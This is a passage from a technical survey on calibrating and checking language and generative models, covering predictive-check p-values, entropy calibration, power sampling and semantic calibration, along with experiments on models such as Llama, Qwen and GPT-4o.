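The full and low-compute versions differ in how they treat uncertainty about the explanation. In an example from the paper, one model has a posterior variance of 1 for the explanation and a noise variance of 0.0001. The other has almost no uncertainty about the explanation and a noise variance of 1. Both models' predictive distributions are essentially the same standard normal. For a test value of 0.5, the low-compute version gives both models a p-value of about 0.62. With an unlimited extension, the full version would give about 0.006 for the first model and 0.62 for the second.

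Jesson and colleagues prefer the full version because a low p-value from it is a sign that the examples leave the task ambiguous. But the first model would get a low p-value from it even if that model were exactly right and only lacked data, so a low p-value can mean either a bad model or too few examples.

### Tables, house numbers and medical questions

The experiments tested whether the p-value predicts which tasks a model can handle. In the first, a small transformer learned from 8,000 artificial datasets, each with 2,000 pairs of numbers scattered around a random curve. The test used 200 new datasets of the same kind and 200 with a different kind of curve. With 40 replicates and 200 generated examples per extension, both versions of the p-value separated the two groups better than chance at every threshold tried, from 0.01 to 0.5.

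In the imaging experiment, a model trained on photographs of house numbers, reduced to 8 by 8 grey pixels, was given a few complete images and half of another, and generated the missing half. Its completions of new house numbers were sensible, even when they showed a different number from the real one. It also completed many MNIST digits sensibly, but sometimes produced odd shapes, and it turned some CIFAR-10 photographs into something like house numbers. Jesson and colleagues counted both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. Labelling every task unfamiliar would have been 66.7% accurate. With 100 replicates and eight generated images per extension, the p-value classified the tasks more accurately than that, which shows only that it has some predictive value.

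For language, they gave Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, between 4 and 64 labelled examples. It did much better than guessing at judging whether film reviews were positive (SST2) and sorting news stories by topic (AG News). It did barely better than guessing at judging whether two medical questions meant the same thing (MQP) and whether one sentence followed from another (RTE). For one pair of questions about dementia, half of its sampled answers were wrong. With 20 replicates and ten generated examples per extension, the full version of the check was more than 50% accurate at identifying the tasks the model could not do, whatever the threshold. The version that needs less computation was also more than 50% accurate, except with few examples and a strict threshold.

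Across the three experiments, the low-compute version raised fewer false alarms, while the full version missed fewer failures. The full version with a threshold of 0.05 was generally the most accurate. But on Google's Gemma-2 9B, the full version often wrongly flagged sentiment tasks at every threshold, and only the low-compute version clearly separated them from the medical tasks.

The language results come from only four datasets. The loss also covers every token of an example, although the label is usually only one of them. The check may therefore have detected that medical questions are worded differently from the model's own samples, not that the model could not compare their meaning. Scoring only the labels would show which explanation is right.

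### Do language models meet the conditions?

An exchangeable model must satisfy the *martingale property*, which means that adding its own samples to its context does not change its predictions on average. For example, after the model sees 50 coin flips, its probability of heads for flip 51 should equal its probability of heads for flip 75, averaged over its own samples of flips 51 to 74. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this on Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

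Falck and colleagues showed language models 50 coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. When the models generated 25 more, most results fell within the range expected from a Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations became more frequent when the models generated 100 more. When shown 100 numbers from a normal distribution instead, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated within 50 generated numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a set of 80 artificial patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin flips.

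These models are now old, and the tasks were deliberately simple. But the results show a conflict in Jesson and colleagues' method, because a longer extension is closer to the theorem's infinite one but gives the model more opportunity to drift. Drift would tend to make real test data look surprising, so it could have caused the false alarms for Gemma-2, although nobody has shown that it did. The theorem therefore at best approximately justifies using the p-value with language models, and the p-value's practical value depends on how well it predicts failures.

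### Calibration error and a single parameter value

Gopal (2021) argues in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* that interval coverage and calibration error are the wrong measures for a model that is uncertain about its parameters. Such a model averages its predictions over many parameter values, but all the test data come from a single value.

In his example, the parameter θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each outcome is normal with mean θ and variance 1. The predictive distribution for one outcome is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. If the true θ is 0.5, only 31% of outcomes fall below the predicted median of 0, and more test data will not bring this share closer to 50%. The PIT values are not uniform for any value of θ, so a model has calibration error even when it represents uncertainty about θ correctly.

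Conversely, if the outcomes are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 2, the calibration error is zero but the model's joint predictions are wrong. It predicts that all the outcomes in a dataset cluster around one θ with a variance of only 1.

The forecaster in this example is the climatological one from the simulated weather, with θ in place of the day's state μ, so its intervals have the right coverage on average over θ. An evaluator who takes one outcome from each of many tasks, each with its own θ, will therefore find uniform PIT values. Gopal himself shows that the PIT value of a single observation is uniform. His objection applies to many outcomes from one task, which is how people usually test a trained network. It does not apply to averages over tasks whose parameters follow the prior, which are the averages that simulation-based calibration uses.

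The problem also shrinks with more training data. After 99 observations, the posterior for θ has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the posterior mean is off by 0.1, 46% or 54% of outcomes fall below the predicted median.

Calibration error is still meaningful in a single task. When θ is 0.5, someone who relies on the stated median of 0 will see 31% of outcomes below it. But this doesn't show that the predictive distribution was wrong given the information available to the model. Gopal therefore uses calibration error as the discrepancy in a posterior predictive check on new data. In the example, the share of outcomes below 0 in a large replicated dataset is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so an observed 31% is unremarkable.

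He tried this on an ensemble of 50 networks fitted to a noisy curve, using test data from a region with no training data. When each replicate used a single network for all data points, the observed calibration error was within the replicates' range (p = 0.197). When each data point used a randomly chosen network, the replicates' range was far narrower and the observed error was outside it. In a second test, an ensemble of image classifiers became less calibrated as photographs became blurrier, but its calibration error stayed within the replicates' range. Some other corruptions, such as random noise, produced errors outside that range.

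However, Gopal's standard was lenient: a check failed only if the observed value lay beyond every replicate. A model that is uncertain enough about its parameters will pass with almost any calibration error, so he also recommends comparing the widths of the replicates' ranges. On the noisy curve, the range for a network with dropout was more than three times as wide as the ensemble's.

Gopal's argument also applies to the faster version of Jesson and colleagues' check, which draws the examples in a replicate independently from the averaged prediction. In his Gaussian example, with no observations to learn from and a very large test set, that version would reject the correct model whenever θ is above 1 or below −1, which happens 32% of the time. Jesson and colleagues' algorithm limits the problem by using replicates no larger than the set of examples in the prompt, and on the artificial curves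 the rate of false alarms stayed close to the chosen threshold. A safer design would generate each replicate from one extended context but compute every loss from the original examples. If the model were correct and exchangeable, and the extension were long, each replicate would then come from the same joint distribution as the real test set.

### The size of an error and the choice of a model

As with PQMass, the p-value combines the size of an error with the amount of test data. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, give a formula for discrepancies that are averages over N test items:

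p ≈ 1 − Φ(Z/s + b), where b = √N (ν₀ − ν)/τ

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and Z is a standard normal variable that represents chance variation in the test set. The discrepancy of a single item has mean ν and standard deviation τ under the model, and mean ν₀ in reality. The ratio of τ to the real standard deviation is s. The p-value is uniform if b is 0 and s is 1.

Suppose a model's spread is right but its mean is 0.05 standard deviations too low. The median p-value is 0.31 with 100 test items, 0.02 with 1,600 and 0.0000003 with 10,000, although the model's error is the same in each case. Since every real model is at least slightly wrong, the check will reject any of them if the test set is large enough and the discrepancy is sensitive to the error. Errors in estimating the model's parameters have the same effect. For a model with fixed estimates, Dutta and Moran's conditions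 for a calibrated p-value typically require far more training items than test items.

One of their experiments shows how much the result of a check depends on the discrepancy. They simulated data from two clusters and fitted a model that assumes the hidden values form a single Gaussian cluster centred on zero. Samples generated from this assumption almost always failed the check, while samples generated from hidden values inferred from observed data passed, with roughly uniform p-values over 500 simulated datasets. The discrepancy was the overall average of the data, and the true hidden values averaged 1.8 in each direction, so the first set of samples failed because their average was wrong. A single cluster with the right mean and spread would have passed, even though the data came from two clusters.

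Reporting the discrepancy in the statistic's own units avoids confusing the size of an error with the size of the test set. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) does this for a model of how participants make choices. For each statistic, such as how often participants switched between options, the researchers subtracted the observed average from the average in each of 2,000 simulated datasets. They accepted the model on that statistic if more than 97.5% of the differences were within ±0.05. The tolerance is a choice, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

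A higher p-value also doesn't mean a better model. In the test with ten digits, Model D had a p-value of 1 and the correct Model A had 0.62, although A assigned the real digits about 20 million times as much probability. Moran and colleagues stress that their check is meant for assessing whether a single model is adequate, not for choosing between models.

Bayesian statisticians usually compare models with a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the observed data after averaging over their parameters. A Bayes factor compares the models without testing whether either fits the data. On the same ten digits, it would favour B over C by a factor of about 10¹⁶, even though B fails the check. Kim and Rockova (2023), in *Deep Bayes Factors*, therefore recommend first checking whether the models fit the data. Their check uses a classifier to compare real data with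 data from the fitted model, as in the classifier two-sample test.

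## Comparing a language model's entropy with its log loss

The p-value of a predictive check depends on the amount of test data, but an evaluator can also report the comparison behind it directly, in nats. A language model is *entropy calibrated* if its average log loss on text it generates equals its average log loss on human text. A model's log loss on its own text is its entropy, so the two quantities are

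H(p) = E[−log p(y | c)], where the model generates y

L(p) = E[−log p(y | c)], where a person wrote y

Here c is the prompt, y is the completion, and both expectations also average over prompts. The *entropy calibration error* is H(p) − L(p). If it is positive, the model's text is too random, and if it is negative, the text is too predictable. Computing H(p) and L(p) does not require the entropy of human text, which is unknown.

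To estimate H, the evaluator samples completions from the model, adds up −log p over the tokens of each, and averages the totals. Replacing each token's −log p with the entropy of the whole next-token distribution gives the same expected value with less noise, but takes more computation. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the entropy version for short texts and the −log p version for long texts, where the two nearly agree. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, show that capping the length of completions can only lower the estimate of total entropy, because the missing tokens would have added to it.

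In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) derive the definition of entropy calibration from ordinary calibration. Just as a classifier's accuracy should match its confidence, a language model's log loss should average h in the contexts where its entropy is h. They study a weaker version, in which the average log loss over all contexts should equal the average entropy.

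### Noise and repetition with the same loss

Suppose that human text of a certain length has an entropy of 100 nats, that noise of the same length has 500, and that the two never overlap. A model that produces noise 99% of the time and otherwise writes like a person has a log loss of 100 + ln 100 = 104.6 nats, as in the mixture argument. So does a model that repeats one fixed phrase 99% of the time. Their entropies are very different:

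| Output | Log loss | Entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like text only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 99% noise, 1% human-like | 104.6 | 496.1 | +391.5 |
| 99% one phrase, 1% human-like | 104.6 | 1.1 | −103.5 |
| 21% noise, 78% one phrase, 1% human-like | 104.6 | 104.6 | 0 |

The entropy of a mixture is the weighted average of the components' entropies plus the entropy of the choice between them. For the noisy model this is 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 100 + 0.06. The difference in the last column reveals a fault that raises the log loss by less than 5 nats, and the sign of the difference shows whether the fault is noise or repetition.

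Repetition is harder to measure from a few samples. With 100 samples from the repetitive model, there is a 37% chance that all of them are the phrase, which would give an entropy estimate of 0.01 nats instead of 1.1.

### Wrong models that pass

The last model in the table is entropy calibrated even though 99% of its output is worthless, because its noise and repetition cancel out in the average. The problem would show up in the losses of individual samples, which would fall into widely separated groups.

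A model can also pass without any cancellation. If it spreads its probability evenly over N texts that include everything people write, its entropy and log loss are both ln N. For example, a program that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an entropy and a log loss of 10.8 nats per token. Model D passes for the same reason, as it did in the predictive check based on log loss. It would also pass the stricter version that groups contexts by entropy, because its entropy is the same in every context.

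The log loss identifies entropy-calibrated models that predict poorly. It equals the entropy of human text plus the KL divergence, so an entropy-calibrated model has more entropy than human text by exactly its KL divergence. Entropy calibration is therefore informative mainly for models that already have a low loss.

### Entropy that rises as the text gets longer

The comparison comes from Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They gave four models passages of real text and had each generate more than 500 continuations. They then measured the entropy of the next word after 700 generated words. The table gives exponentials of the per-word values, so that they are on the same scale as perplexity:

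| Model and training text | Perplexity on human text | Exponential of entropy after 700 words |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, the gap between entropy and log loss is ln(61.2/23.7), or about 0.95 nats per token. GPT-2's training data were not public, so Braverman and colleagues used *New York Times* articles as the human text.

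The usual explanation is the error accumulation described earlier, in which a model that continues its own text builds on its mistakes. Braverman and colleagues give an extreme example. Their model is perfect except that at each word it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words, where T is the number of words in the text. If T is 1,000, the extra log loss is only 0.001 nats per word, yet 63% of texts switch before the end, and 37% of all words are random. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per word and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the model's entropy is about 5.9 nats per word.

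They also prove an upper limit on the gap per word:

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

Here ε is the divergence per word and M is the vocabulary size. The limit applies after mixing in a little uniform noise to rule out extremely small probabilities. In the example, the limit is about 15 nats, while the entropy of a word cannot exceed 10.8 nats. Even a very low divergence therefore guarantees nothing about the entropy of a long text.

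### Larger models

Cao and colleagues tested whether the problem disappears as models grow. They used 19 base models, which are trained only to predict text, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 128-token passages of human text for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers took 5,000 passages from each of three datasets, which contain Wikipedia articles (WikiText), stories (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests).

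The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the start of a passage to the end. The entropy of the text they generated was higher and kept rising. On Wikipedia and stories, this entropy rose about as fast for large models as for small ones.

Cao and colleagues fitted a power law, with calibration error proportional to model size raised to an exponent. The exponent was about −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times larger would have an error about 11% smaller on text and 50% smaller on code. On text, the newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, improved somewhat more with size than the older ones, with exponents around −0.13 compared with about 0.

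Their explanation is that a model goes wrong after generating something it rarely saw in training. In a simplified version, the training data are m independent tokens, and the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^a. The model reproduces the frequencies it saw, but switches to a high-entropy distribution once it generates a token that it saw only once. For large m, the chance of this at each step is proportional to

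m^(1/a − 1)

If a is close to 1, this chance barely falls as the data grow, because more data always bring new rare tokens. If a is 1.5, it falls as m^(−1/3). Cao and colleagues measured a as 0.92 for Wikipedia, 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for code, so the predicted exponents are 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33. The simplified model also predicts that entropy rises in proportion to the number of tokens generated, as long as most texts have not yet gone wrong.

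The match is suggestive, but it rests on three datasets, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The formula does not strictly apply to Wikipedia, because it assumes an infinite vocabulary, for which a power law is not a valid distribution when a is below 1. Their simulations with a finite vocabulary did not cover this case, since they used only values of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 for a. The theory also concerns the amount of training data, whereas the experiment compared Pythia models of different sizes that were all trained on the same data, so the theory does not predict any particular effect of size.

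When Qwen2.5-14B continued Wikipedia articles, the excerpts with the lowest entropy, below 1 nat per token, included a long list of tropical storms and text copied from the training data. Excerpts near 2.5 nats were fluent, and those above about 5 were incoherent. MAUVE, a separate measure of similarity to human text, was also best at intermediate entropies. But entropy does not measure accuracy. One of the fluent excerpts dates a television premiere to August 13 and "the following evening" to August 19. Entropy also does not distinguish differences in wording from differences in meaning.

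### Lower temperature and instruction tuning

People can get long, coherent texts from these models because they usually lower the temperature, discard improbable tokens, or use a model trained further to follow instructions, instead of sampling from a base model's full distribution. Each of these changes generally lowers the entropy but raises the log loss on human text.

Suppose a model correctly gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%. Its entropy and log loss are both 0.61 nats. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 84% and 16%, which lowers the entropy to 0.43 nats but raises the log loss to 0.68. Base models predict the next token of human text fairly well because they are trained to. They have trouble mainly when continuing from their own mistakes. Lowering the temperature makes mistakes rarer, but it also distorts predictions that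 were already good. Discarding tokens is even worse for log loss, which becomes infinite if the human text contains a discarded token.

Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 down to 0.8. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for models of different sizes, as expected from their similar calibration errors. Instruction tuning also brought entropy closer to log loss, but in the largest Qwen2.5 models it lowered entropy too far, to below log loss. In Llama 3, however, instruction tuning seemed to increase calibration error, which Cao and colleagues suspect is due to a fault in how the software splits text into tokens for these models.

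They interpret the higher log loss as reduced diversity, because a model with a low log loss must give some probability to everything people write. This is reasonable for temperature, but less so for instruction tuning. A tuned model may have a high log loss on Wikipedia because it has learned to write in a different style, even if its answers are varied. The diversity measure discussed earlier, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over valid answers, could then give a different result from log loss.

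Tuning also lowers entropy per token in newer models. Cheng and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts in four tasks. For Gemma's stories, tuning lowered entropy from 2.08 to 0.80 nats per token but raised the entropy of a whole story from 692 to 892 nats, because the tuned model wrote longer stories. An evaluator therefore has to state whether a result is per token or per text.

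These newer results seem to contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that entropy rises as a text gets longer. Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls with length in both base and tuned models, and Cheng and colleagues found that base models' longer outputs tend to have less entropy per token. Both studies discarded improbable tokens during sampling. Yang and colleagues kept the most probable tokens that together had 90% of the probability, and Cheng and colleagues kept the top 100. If rare tokens cause the rise in entropy, removing them should prevent it. However, truncation may not be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues report similar results when they estimate entropy from the top 5,000 tokens, and both studies used different tasks from Cao and colleagues. Running all three sampling methods on the same prompts would help test whether truncation explains the difference.

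A model can be calibrated even if its entropy falls, because its entropy should match its log loss on human text for the same task. Measuring that loss requires the model's probabilities for text it did not write, so outsiders cannot run this test on a model that only returns samples.

### Calibration without a higher loss

Braverman and colleagues showed that, in principle, entropy calibration need not raise the log loss. Their method raises the probability of each whole text to a power:

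p_α(y) = p(y)^(1+α) / Z

Z is the total over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The log loss of p_α on human text is (1 + α) times the original model's loss plus log Z. Its slope with respect to α is the original model's loss on human text minus the original model's loss on text from p_α. At the best α the slope is zero, so these two losses are equal, and therefore the entropy of p_α equals its log loss on human text. This log loss cannot be higher than the original model's, because α = 0 gives the original model.

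Suppose the model that produces noise 99% of the time gives all noise texts one probability and all human-like texts another. Each noise text is then far less probable than each human-like one. With α = 0.05, the share of noise falls from 99% to about one in four million, and the log loss falls from 104.6 to almost exactly 100 nats.

But nobody can compute Z for real models, because it is a sum over every possible text. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for the power method. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature rescales the probabilities separately at each token, while the power method rescales them once for whole texts. Suppose a model chooses between two first tokens with equal probability. One has a single possible continuation and the other has 100 equally likely ones. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives the first token 99% of the probability, but halving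 the temperature leaves it at 50%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two methods differ in general.

The power method thus penalizes tokens that lead to high entropy later. Braverman and colleagues approximated it by adjusting each word's probability according to the entropy of the word after it. On an LSTM, this lowered the exponential of entropy in long texts by almost 20 points. Cao and colleagues use the entropy of the whole remaining text, F:

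new p(token) ∝ p(token)^(1+α) × exp(−α F)

In the example with two first tokens, F is 0 for one and ln 100 for the other, so with α = 1 the formula also gives 99%. In general, it is a first-order approximation to the power method.

They prove that a procedure based on this formula can calibrate a model in polynomial time without raising its log loss. The procedure works backwards from the last token. At each position, it chooses the α that minimizes the log loss, then trains predictors of F to use at the position before it. The theorem assumes that an efficient algorithm can learn to predict F from noisy examples, with an average error of at most δ on new human text. If the search for each α is also nearly exact, the calibration error is at most about 2δ per token.

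This assumption is strong, because F can be thousands of nats near the start of a long text, and guaranteeing a calibration error below 0.1 nats per token would require predicting F to within 0.05 nats on average. The proof also has a gap. It bounds the average error for each fixed token, then applies that bound to the next token in the text, which depends on the text so far. The error could therefore be larger than the bound by a factor of up to the vocabulary size. More training data for the predictors would compensate for this, so the conclusion about polynomial time should still hold.

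Cao and colleagues say the procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. With 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 51 million predictors, and each training example requires generating many continuations.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) introduces a practical version, EPIC, that looks only four tokens ahead and computes the future entropy for just a few candidate tokens. Its guarantee covers the entropy that follows when the model adds one token to human text, not the entropy of a long generation. In the paper's experiments, however, the entropy of generated text stayed close to the target log loss, while three common methods of discarding tokens persistently missed it. A language model judge preferred EPIC's stories to those from min-p, one of these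 three methods, 58% of the time. EPIC also solved 85.4% of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.3% when the model always chose the most probable token. The reported percentages are all consistent with a set of 82 problems, which would make the difference only five problems.

Other researchers now sample approximately from the power distribution itself, but to improve reasoning rather than calibration. The original method repeatedly proposes changes to a text and accepts or rejects them using the model's probabilities. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes this method and offers an alternative that needs less computation. These methods can sharpen too much. When *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied a power of 4 to Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics, 13.1% of answers ended in repetition, compared with 6.7% under ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. There is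 no reason to expect a power of 4 to make entropy equal log loss. The calibrating power is the one that minimizes log loss on human text, and in the example with noise a power of 1.05 was enough.

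## Calibration of text answers by meaning and frequency

Entropy and log loss treat every string as a separate outcome, but the same answer can have many wordings. Suppose a language model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 25%, "It's Paris" 25%, "The capital of France is Paris" 20% and "Rome" 30%. The most probable string is wrong, although 70% of the model's answers are right. Another model might give "Paris" 70% and "Rome" 30%. Both models are equally confident that the capital is Paris, but their probabilities for the string "Paris" differ by a factor of almost three. With longer answers, the probability of any exact wording becomes tiny.

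Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure confidence in the meaning instead:

1. Show the model five worked examples and a question, and sample 50 answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.
2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Take the largest group's share as the model's confidence.
4. Check whether that group's answer is correct.

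If 35 of the model's 50 answers to a question name Paris, 10 name Rome and 5 name Berlin, its confidence in Paris is 70%. The evaluator repeats this for thousands of questions and compares confidence with accuracy. If the model is right on 70 of every 100 questions on which its confidence is 70%, it is *semantically calibrated* at that level. If it is right on only 60, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Accuracy here is a frequency across questions, not across repeated completions of the same context, because a trivia question usually has only one right answer.

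With too few samples, the share that give the most common answer overstates the model's confidence. With one sample, that share is always 100%. *Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's calibration error on a set of mathematics problems was 16.4% with one sample per problem, 9.6% with three and 3.2% with 100. Some bias remains even with 50 samples. If a calibrated model gives each of two answers a 50% probability, the more common answer's share of those samples averages about 56%.

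### The judge and the rest of the distribution

For most mathematics answers, Nakkiran and colleagues extract the final result and compare the text directly. For other answers, a second language model, Qwen3-14B, shortens each one and decides which of them agree. Its mistakes affect the measured confidence. If it treated "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different, 35 correct answers might be split into groups of 20 and 15. The measured confidence would then fall from 70% to 40%, and the model being tested would look underconfident. Merging answers that differ would have the opposite effect. Some questions also have no obvious level of detail at which two answers count as the same, so a model can be calibrated under one reasonable grouping but not under another.

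The measure also ignores how the model divides its probability among the other answers. In the half-covered digit example, where the truth is a 3 in 70% of cases and an 8 in the rest, we can treat each digit as a meaning. The overconfident Model B fails, with 99% confidence and 70% accuracy. But a model that draws 3s 70% of the time and 5s otherwise passes, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, although a 5 never fits the visible strokes. The even model, which draws 3s and 8s equally often, also passes. Its largest group is equally likely to be 3s or 8s, so its confidence and accuracy are both about 50%.

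Errors can also cancel, as in coverage tests. A model that is 70% confident on both history and sport would pass if it were right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of an equal number of sport questions.

### An equivalence with log loss

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a theorem that connects this kind of calibration to likelihood. For any grouping of strings, whether or not the groups correspond to meanings, a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of the following kind lowers its expected log loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by eᵗ, where t may depend on the model's confidence in that group, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

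The reason is short. Consider all the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be its accuracy on them. The adjustment changes the average log loss by

ln(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t

The first term comes from the rescaling. The second comes from multiplying the correct answer's probability by eᵗ, which happens in a share a of cases. The expression has slope c − a at t = 0 and curves upwards everywhere, so making no adjustment is best exactly when confidence equals accuracy.

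If the model is 70% confident but only 60% accurate, the best t is about −0.44. This lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the log loss by 0.023 nats per answer. The reduction doesn't depend on how the answer is worded, because the probability of every string in the group changes by the same factor.

This result partly supports training on likelihood. A model can be many nats away from the true distribution in how it words its answers and still have calibrated confidence in what they mean. Training doesn't require a definition of meaning, because miscalibrated confidence in meanings also raises the loss on exact strings. The theorem also shows that some of the bad models in the mixture argument are easy to improve. If all noise counts as one group, Model C, which returns noise 99% of the time, could lower its loss by up to 4.6 nats just by scaling down that group's probability.

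The theorem gives less support for using held-out likelihood as a measure of calibration. An evaluator cannot tell from a log loss of 100 nats whether an adjustment could still lower it by 0.023 nats. The evaluator has to apply the adjustment and compare the losses with and without it on the same questions, so that the unknown entropy of the data cancels. In the example, the gain would equal two standard errors with about 370 questions.

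### From theorem to conjecture

To conclude that ordinary training produces semantic calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps, which they support but do not prove.

They assume that training finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible because developers watch the held-out loss and stop before it starts to rise. An earlier theorem supports the weaker claim that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments. Real training does not reach that minimum exactly.

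They also need the adjustments to be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make answers that name Paris less likely, the model has to change the probability of its first token before it has settled on a wording. The adjusted probability of each token is proportional to

p(token) × (1 − g + g·eᵗ)

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if the model chooses that token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original ones and the values of g. But a network that could represent a calculation will not necessarily learn it.

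The researchers therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated if it can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over meanings, even if it does not know which answer is correct. The questions must also resemble the training data, so the researchers would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. They do not expect calibration of the whole distribution over meanings, because that would require optimality against a far larger set of adjustments, too large to learn efficiently.

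### Base models, tuned models and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this prediction in more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contained mathematics problems and two contained factual questions. The models answered in a few words or in one sentence. On the mathematics problems, they also answered by reasoning step by step.

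Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or one sentence. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters had low error. The answers are short, so the rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues found in long generated texts has little chance to develop.

Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, a version tuned only to imitate example answers was better calibrated than one that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Imitation tuning still uses log loss, which is a proper score, but the loss in direct preference optimization is not. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also traces the problem to post-training, the stage that turns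 a base model into an assistant. It found worse calibration in tuned models, whether confidence was measured from answer probabilities or from the models' own statements of how certain they were.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the model's answers. This fits the theory, because the model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. To check this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question. Where the add-on predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This test covered only five sizes of one model family, in three answer styles, on one dataset.

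Zhao and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They sampled answers from eight Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that reasoned through 10,000 problems, and with enough samples most models had a calibration error below 10%. Ten percent is a loose standard, and the mix of problems may account for some of the disagreement. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on harder ones, so these errors could partly cancel in a mixed set. Zhao and colleagues' results also varied with difficulty. With 100 samples per problem, Qwen3-4B had an error of 3.2% on the easier of two test sets and 19.5% on the other, which consists of problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition.

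### When the prompt states the frequencies

If a prompt describes a coin with a 70% chance of heads and asks for one flip, the true distribution is known. The evaluator can repeat the prompt as often as necessary, so the evaluation is not limited to one true completion per context.

Some language models fail this test even though they can describe the distribution correctly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the first option in all 200 calls. When asked to state the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. When the target was 50% for the number 1 and 50% for the number 5, it correctly avoided 2, 3 and 4 but also never chose 5.

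The error is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Over five tasks, GPT-4o's samples had an average distance of 0.52 from the target, and none of seven changes to the prompt brought it below 0.43. The distributions it described had a distance of 0.03. Raising the temperature would not have helped much. On some targets, the log probabilities of the top two options differed by 14 nats or more, so a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the software allows at most 2.

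Instruction tuning made the models that Jang and colleagues tested less reliable samplers, though the base models were not reliable either. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage, the distance increased at each step of post-training. More training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect.

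Mistral was reportedly tuned by imitation, which trains on log loss, without reinforcement learning, so training on log loss did not prevent the damage. This does not contradict the theorem, because log loss rewards calibration only on data like the training data. Tuning data probably contain few prompts whose answers vary at a stated frequency.

The failure matters to researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents. On 100 opinion questions, Jang and colleagues combined the answers of 100 simulated people and got an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking the model once for the distribution of answers reduced the average distance to 0.22.

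*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), which found the same gap between description and behaviour for coins and dice, proposes a workaround in which the prompt instructs the model to carry out rejection sampling, a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed draws. Other researchers change the model itself. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, use reinforcement learning. For each prompt they draw a group of samples and give each one the reward

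2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other samples with that outcome)

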